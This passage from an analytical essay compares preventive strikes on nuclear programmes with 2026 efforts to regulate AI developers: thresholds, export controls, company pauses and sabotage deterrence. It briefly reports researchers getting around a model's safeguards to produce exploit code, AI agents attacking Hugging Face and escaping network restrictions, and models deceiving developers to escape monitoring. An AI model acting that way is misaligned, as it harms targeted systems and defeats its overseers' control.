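Both strikes hit governments that denied wanting a bomb, while China and North Korea, which by the end made little secret of wanting one, built theirs. Openness did not protect these two countries, but their ability to do their enemies much more harm than Iraq or Syria could may have. That ability probably also made them less afraid to be open. Israel also felt more threatened by its neighbours than the United States did by China or North Korea, so five cases cannot show whether the risk of retaliation or the level of perceived threat made the difference.

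### What the statistical studies found

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tried to separate such causes by collecting every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two states had fought each other before, when the suspected proliferator was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policy interests diverged. They found little sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers.

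That last result seems to contradict the cases of China and North Korea, and Fuhrmann writes elsewhere that the United States held back from attacking either country partly because the military costs were too high. One likely explanation is that the study groups strikes with plans that leaders considered and then dropped, so the American plan of 1994 counts as a case in which a government wanted to attack. Such data are better suited to showing why leaders consider a strike than what stops them at the last moment. Fuhrmann reports that in the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, then called it off, and that Indian officials feared international condemnation.

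A second study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), examined what 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 achieved. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombers missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities but left others untouched because the United States did not know they existed. Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the successful attacks came well before the target could have built a bomb, which is when international law gives an attacker the least justification.

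The 16 attacks are too few to support precise conclusions, and they are not independent, since several hit the same place. Iraq, for example, repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr during their war in the 1980s. Braut-Hegghammer counts only three campaigns aimed specifically at stopping a nuclear programme, in Norway, Iraq and Syria. Measuring the delay from these three also requires guessing how fast each programme would otherwise have gone, and guesses about Osirak differ widely.

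The estimates about causes are uncertain too. Fuhrmann and Kreps put the effect of earlier violent conflict at 2.845 in their statistical model, with a standard error of 1.006. The usual 95 per cent range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past fighting very probably matters, but the top of the range is about five times the bottom. Another team later ran the same data and code and got the same figure, which rules out a calculation error but does not test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified each case.

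Fuhrmann's finding about democracies deserves similar caution. He observes that every attack on a state without nuclear weapons had a non-democratic target, although several democracies had also considered building a bomb. If there were ten such democracies and each had a 20 per cent chance of being attacked, there would still be an 11 per cent chance that none of them was. Many of these democracies were also allies of the countries most able to bomb them, which may have protected them more than being democratic did.

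### Preventive war when the builder can hide

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, political scientists then both at Yale, offered a theory of when such attacks happen in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Their model has two states. One can invest in a weapon that would make it much stronger, and the other can attack before the weapon is ready. In simplified form, the rival attacks if

p × L > C

This is the threshold rule for a war that is certain to work. L and C are still the loss and the cost, but p is now the chance that the other state is building the weapon. That chance depends on what the other state expects its rival to do.

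If the rival can see everything, p is either 0 or 1, and no war happens. When L is greater than C, the other state does not build because the rival would certainly attack if it did. When L is less than C, a threat to attack is not credible, so the other state builds if it wants to and the rival tolerates it. War becomes possible when L is greater than C and the other state can hide its work. That state may then gamble on finishing in secret, and the rival, knowing this, cannot treat a lack of evidence as proof of innocence.

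The more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't building a weapon. If C, the harm the rival expects from war, is a tenth of L, the harm it expects from the state getting the bomb, it attacks once it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 10 per cent. It may therefore attack a state that is almost 90 per cent likely to be innocent. If C is half of L, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The threat of an effective war also deters most states that would otherwise build, so a larger share of the remaining suspects are innocent. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States began on weak evidence and expected to win easily.

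The model assumes that a war settles the matter, but Iraq tried harder to build a bomb after the raid on Osirak. It also assumes that leaders estimate C well, and they often do not. The model still helps to explain why governments seldom announce early that they are building a bomb. A state whose rival would attack a known builder has good reason to keep quiet, and a state that announces its project anyway probably believes that C is too high for anyone to attack. North Korea declared its weapons in 2005, after it had removed its plutonium from the site that American aircraft could have bombed in 1994.

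### The programmes that were hardest to stop

Past strikes on nuclear programmes have mostly hit weak states with a few known sites, because those were the strikes leaders were willing to order. *Unfair Fights*, a theoretical study, likewise finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the rising state begins much weaker than its rival. Bombing a large country with many hidden plants may therefore cause even shorter delays than the modest ones Kreps and Fuhrmann found.

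The evidence on sanctions is biased in the opposite direction. If the threat of sanctions persuades vulnerable countries not to start a nuclear programme, researchers have no programme to study. They mainly see sanctions on governments that had already decided to bear them, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

The programmes most worth stopping are often those of strong and hostile governments, and that strength makes the programmes hard to stop. Waiting tends to make this worse, because by the time a government's purpose is clear, it may have experts, spare equipment and hidden material. Nuclear declarations therefore often come after the easier measures have mostly stopped working. AI developers have declared their aim much earlier, before any of them has built AGI and while their own governments can still restrain them by passing a law.

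## What can be done about AI developers, and what has been done

Governments that host AI developers can pass laws, send inspectors or order a company to withdraw a product. In June 2026 the United States ordered a company to restrict its newest models out of concern about hacking, not about the company's plans for more powerful AI.

### An announcement that breaks no law

If a company announced plans for a private nuclear arsenal, as in Gooen's example, American prosecutors would not need a new policy. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon outside the government's own programme, or to attempt or conspire to do so, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to ban private groups from making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The police could open a case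 based on the announcement, before knowing whether the company had any uranium.

No treaty or general law makes it an offence to build AGI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable a system may be. A government that believes everything OpenAI says about its plans therefore has no breach to cite, and would have to base any objection on the danger alone. By contrast, when the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, governments that disagreed about Iran's intentions could point to obligations it had failed to meet.

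Legislators could change this. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules can constrain the development of the most capable models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But the laws passed so far mostly require developers to explain and report what they do.

### What the rules count instead

Existing rules apply to a developer based on what officials can count or test, regardless of what the developer says it is trying to build.

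| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or designation by the European Commission | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar tests of compute and revenue | Similar to California's, with faster reporting |
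| US executive order of June 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | Voluntary sharing of models before release |

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute as the European threshold and five times as much as the Californian one. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities are comparable. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or order them to withdraw a model. Among other American states, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules. Connecticut has concentrated on protecting whistleblowers.

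California's revenue test is a reasonable way to spare small firms paperwork, but it does not depend on what a firm has said it will do. Safe Superintelligence plans to build only a superintelligence, yet the law's fuller duties do not apply to it unless its revenue reaches $500 million a year. If it has trained nothing above 10²⁶ FLOP, the law does not apply to it at all. A company that sold a popular chatbot and had no interest in superintelligence could face much heavier duties.

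Incident rules have gaps too. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only under another clause. That clause covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California is still deciding how to apply the law, and its choices will affect AI governance elsewhere. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November the state also released proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

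The federal order of 2 June 2026 comes closest to testing for danger directly. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), must develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and set the score at which a model is covered. Developers may then give the government access up to 30 days before release. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Keeping the test secret may make it harder to cheat, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply it consistently.

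### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, a week after that executive order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems.

On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for everyone to be sure of complying, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most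 significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary and other senior officials about it shortly before the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the letter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

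Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could write it, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an incentive to make the finding look minor, but a false claim would have been risky because Amazon and the government had the report and could have run the same comparison. If Anthropic was right, the order removed very little danger, because an attacker could do the same work with models that stayed online.

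Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the government's side to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did such assessments. He also acknowledged that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, but said they did not have to.

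### A power designed for exports

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The procedure is quick, but it was poorly suited to an AI model that people use over the internet, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

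The harder question was whether Anthropic had exported anything. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". A user who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay argues that this would probably not be enough, because the rules do not count handing over software in machine-readable form as a release, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the original code from it.

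The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Its new letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, 2026), and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

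By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quicker warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for testing and research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

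### Two claims about what prompted the order

In a Persuasion article calling for a ban on superintelligence, Andrea Miotti presents the background as a simple chain of events. Miotti writes that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, "confirmed" that an earlier Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, and that this led to the executive order. The next part of the article, on the export controls and the shutdown, is accurate.

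The claim about Rudd is second-hand. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* traces it to Senator Mark Warner, who said on 11 June that Rudd had told him so, and adds that no agency had publicly confirmed it. Officials later explained that the model had quickly found flaws in a controlled exercise and had not exploited them, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. That ability is still alarming, but a reader of Miotti's article would think that Mythos had actually broken into the systems.

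Warner also spoke nine days after Trump signed the order, so his public remark cannot have caused it. Officials may have known about the exercise earlier, and the order's emphasis on hacking suggests they were worried about something similar. The available record supports the weaker claim that concern about what the models could do motivated both the order and the export controls.

No official cited Anthropic's plans for powerful AI as a reason for the controls, and the controls did not stop those plans. Anthropic kept the model, and the order did not forbid it to train a more capable one, although excluding foreign staff could have slowed some research. Under the threshold rule, the order had a substantial cost, because it took a product away from users worldwide for more than two weeks, and its e for the danger of AGI was close to zero.

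It did show that the American government could make a leading developer withdraw a model within hours. Alston & Bird point out that the executive order had expressly disclaimed any power to require licences for AI models. Yet ten days later Commerce required one. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request that month, and Sam Altman complained about "the government picking the customers". A voluntary rule backed by such a threat can change behaviour without a new law, but companies have to guess what will provoke officials. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters were replacing rules that applied equally to everyone.

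### Pauses by the developers themselves

The companies responded to the summer's agent attacks before any government required them to. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. After another agent got past network restrictions in September, OpenAI announced the broader pause that the Associated Press reported.

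These pauses followed incidents, and the companies decided how long they lasted. The next important pause followed a forecast, and Dario Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic wanted the next model to meet a higher standard of safety than it could yet achieve. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued.

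Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The claim is plausible. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a developer that stands still for six weeks falls behind a rival by a factor of

2^(1.4 / 4) ≈ 1.27

so the rival's model could handle tasks about 27 per cent longer. Anthropic continued some research, so it would lose less than that. Its competitors did not stop. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

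The delay is a fairly costly signal that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, and more convincing than another essay would be. It came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a management interested only in the share price would have preferred to announce good news. But Anthropic might also benefit from the laws it wants. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that regulation for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let incumbents write the rules and shut out competitors. He also complained that Amodei had said nothing about controlling the officials who would hold the kill switch.

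### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In September, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies and coordination across the industry. The second part, published in November, proposed five principles for American law, because he doubted that voluntary promises would bind everyone. Companies would have to assess the risks before each training run and each release, and a regulator could ban a model that proved too dangerous.

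Amodei's most original proposal concerns recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now bars it from working on future models, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He compares the wait to the control rods that keep a reactor's chain reaction from running away.

Suppose that each new model helps to build the next, and that training eventually takes almost no time. With a wait of w days, a company could then go through at most 365 / w generations in a year, which is about 26 with Anthropic's present wait, six with a 60-day wait, and four with a 90-day wait. The two longer waits would give people at least two or three months to study each model before it influenced its successor.

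The limit has some weaknesses. It controls how often a new model starts work on the next one, but not how large an improvement each one makes. Older models could keep doing research during the wait. An inspector would also have to know which model had written which piece of code, and a company could gain much by breaking the limit while leaving little evidence outside its own computers. Still, the limit addresses the step that worries people most, and it applies before anything has gone wrong.

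A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. There is no agreed scale for measuring such a limit.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it morally binding, but it contains no legal penalty.

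After a meeting at the White House on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" for an independent board committee to meet by then. The controls are supposed to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as the agents had done that summer. The companies will choose and pay the auditors, so readers will need to treat the auditors' reports with the same caution as the companies' own.

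In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It began work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the force's stated purpose is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps leading the world in superintelligence, and that Trump does not share the fear that AI could destroy humanity.

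The American government has adopted the developers' term for their goal and made winning the race official policy. This is the clearest sign that it has heard what they announced. Governments responded in much the same way to the warning from Frisch and Peierls, by building the bomb.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that were available on 4 December:

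- The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require a set level of human oversight.

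The last power would, in effect, let the government forbid fully automated AI research. Of the provisions in the three bills, it comes closest to a rule against what the developers say they intend to do. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of it would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow more than twentyfold in that period. The draft's emergency powers would start almost immediately, so the government could respond to an alarming development without waiting 18 months.

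Democrats, who will take control of Congress in January 2027, argue that the rapid growth of AI demands action, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). To enact a law, they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### Words, capability or an incident

The events of 2026 allow a rough answer to the question of what moves governments and companies to act.

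| Measure | Main prompt | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Hacking ability | Voluntary for developers |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Hacking ability and a reported way around safeguards | Binding for 18 days |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Incidents | The company's own decision |
| White House accord, 29 September | Probably incidents and warnings from executives | Voluntary |
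| Anthropic's delay, announced 30 November | Expected ability | The company's own decision |
| SAFE AI Act, December | Incidents and expected ability | Not yet law |

A capability that officials could demonstrate in an afternoon prompted the only binding federal measure in the table. Developers' declarations of intent had been public for years without producing anything comparable. The declarations may have contributed, since an official who has read about superintelligence for years is probably quicker to believe a worrying test result, but their effect is hard to separate from other influences. The prompts listed for the accord and the bill are inferred from their timing and contents.

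### The talks between the United States and China

An American law cannot slow a Chinese company, which is the most common argument against passing one. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called simply an AI dialogue in its statement. Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November.

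A channel for incidents resembles the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. It does not limit what either country builds. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Chinese officials would need to learn quickly that nobody had ordered it. Such a call is easy to imagine after the attacks of 2026, since OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

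The disagreement about the name may matter later, because a government that agrees to talk about superintelligence has accepted it as a subject for negotiation, while talks about "AI" could cover anything from export controls to deepfakes. Talks still leave Daley's problem unsolved, since a country that expects a permanent lead has little reason to warn its rival.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

If talks fail, a state that fears a rival's AI project might threaten to wreck it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes a theory of such threats called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and has since gone to Meta to lead its work on superintelligence.

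The theory starts from the fear that a state with a decisive lead in AI could dominate the others or lose control of its system and endanger everyone, which would give its rivals a strong reason to stop it. They could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Since every state would expect this response, none would make an all-out bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

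A little algebra shows what the threat depends on. Let G be what a state would gain from winning, D the damage that sabotage would do to it, d the chance that a rival notices in time and acts, and s the chance that the sabotage then works. A bid for dominance is worth

(1 − d × s) × G − d × D

If G is 100, D is 20, and both d and s are 0.9, the bid is worth 19 − 18 = 1, so even a small additional risk would deter it. If d falls to 0.5, so that the rival has only an even chance of noticing and acting, the bid is worth 55 − 10 = 45, and the threat does little to deter it.

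Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) have concentrated on how a state would know when to strike. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would have been obvious. MAIM requires a state to strike before a rival builds superintelligence, with no clear sign of when to do so. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raised this difference soon after the proposal appeared. A training run for a superintelligence may look much like one for a better chatbot. If the trigger is vague, a state may wait too long, or it may attack a harmless project and start the conflict it feared.

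Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states can identify the most dangerous step, which they call "intelligence recursion". This is when AI systems do AI research by themselves and improve much faster than people could improve them. States could declare this the point at which they will intervene, and spies inside the companies could report when it was near. A state that is only fairly sure a rival is close can start with something milder than bombing, such as corrupting a few files, which would only waste the rival's time and money if the state was wrong.

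The reply is fairly good for the lowest steps but weaker for the higher ones, because AI research is being automated gradually. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from 26 per cent to 50, or to 90, a planner in Beijing would have to decide from the company's own figures whether it had crossed the threshold. Small acts of sabotage could also lead to larger ones if the victim retaliated.

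Declarations would be unusually important under MAIM. An American regulator would see OpenAI's 2028 target for an automated AI researcher as a company's ambition, which it may well miss, but a foreign state that has adopted intelligence recursion as its trigger for intervention would see it as a date to be ready by. The more a company advertises the goal, the more reason that state has to prepare, even if the company is exaggerating to impress investors.

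### When a rival might strike first

In other, more general work at RAND, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash have examined what would make a preventive attack more likely in the race for advanced AI. The main considerations resemble those in the nuclear cases. Leaders have to expect a large and harmful shift of power, believe that an attack would prevent it or delay it long enough to matter, and think they could bear the retaliation.

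At present the second and third conditions would be hard to meet between the United States and China. Bombing a data centre would destroy expensive chips, but the engineers would survive, and copies of the weights might be on a drive elsewhere. The attacker would also be striking a nuclear power. China's nuclear programme in 1964 was a much easier target, and President Johnson's advisers still decided against an unprovoked attack. The first condition is uncertain because nobody knows how much military power AGI would bring. That uncertainty should discourage an attack while AGI seems distant, but it could encourage one in a crisis, when leaders imagine the worst.

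Karl Mueller has also written about how to avert such attacks. In terms of the threshold rule, a state that fears attack can try to change each quantity its rival has to estimate. It can lower p by letting the rival see that it is not seeking dominance. It can lower e by spreading out its equipment and backing up its models, though this also makes the project harder to inspect. It can raise C by making retaliation more certain, which may frighten the rival further. Or it can lower L by offering the rival a share of the benefits, if the rival believes the offer.

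The fearful state can also lower L on its own. David Frelinger and Mueller propose a Rideout strategy, in which a government tries to make a rival's lead in AI survivable. The name recalls the nuclear planner's phrase for absorbing an attack before responding. The government could repair its computer networks, keep its nuclear forces able to retaliate even if an enemy had far better software, and prepare to copy or catch up with the rival's advances.

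If such preparations halved the loss in the earlier example, the threshold for the forceful measure would double from 10 to 20 per cent. The government would have less reason to attack, and the defences it had paid for would also be useful against ordinary hackers. Preparation works best when the danger is a shift of power. It offers little protection against a superintelligence that had escaped everyone's control, since that would threaten the state that had prepared as much as the one that built it.

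### Companies at home and projects abroad

These strategies of threat and endurance are for projects that a government cannot regulate. A government has far better tools when the developer is on its own territory. The Commerce Department stopped the distribution of Fable 5 with a letter, without anyone having to estimate how many people would die. If Anthropic had refused, the government could have gone to court, fined the company or prosecuted its managers. A bad order can also be reversed, as this one was, whereas Israel could not have rebuilt Osirak after discovering a mistake.

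A government can therefore act on much weaker evidence at home than abroad. It can require reports from every developer above a certain size without accusing any of them of wrongdoing, and it can tighten the rules as it learns more. The obstacles are mostly political, because the government also wants the taxes, products and military advantages that the companies provide.

Governments without a leading developer have fewer choices. The European Union can impose conditions on selling models to its 450 million people, and a company may accept them to keep the market. But the AI Act does not cover most research on a model before the developer puts it on the market, so a company that kept a superintelligence for its own use could largely avoid the Act. Canada or India could object to an American project but would depend on the US government to act. On 12 June, users in both countries lost access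 to Fable 5 because of an American decision in which they had no say.

A hostile power's AGI project poses the same problem as a hostile power's nuclear program. A state can withhold chips, as the United States has tried to do with China, offer an agreement, or make threats, but it has no right to send in inspectors. It needs much stronger evidence to use force than to regulate a developer at home, and it will usually have less.

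Another difference is who makes the decisions. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, a political scientist who studies how states built the nuclear non-proliferation regime, has pointed to company executives who decide alone whether to release a powerful model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld an early Mythos model from the public because of what it could do to other people's computers. That may well have been the right decision, but no law required it, and a less careful company with the same model could have released it.

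No private person ever had that kind of authority over the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project employed large companies, but the American president decided how to use what they made, and after 1946 a public commission owned the material. Foreign governments therefore knew whom to bargain with or deter. With AI, they may be trying to influence a chief executive who answers to shareholders and can change his mind overnight. Only the executive's own government can take over part of the decision without threatening force, because it can do so by law.
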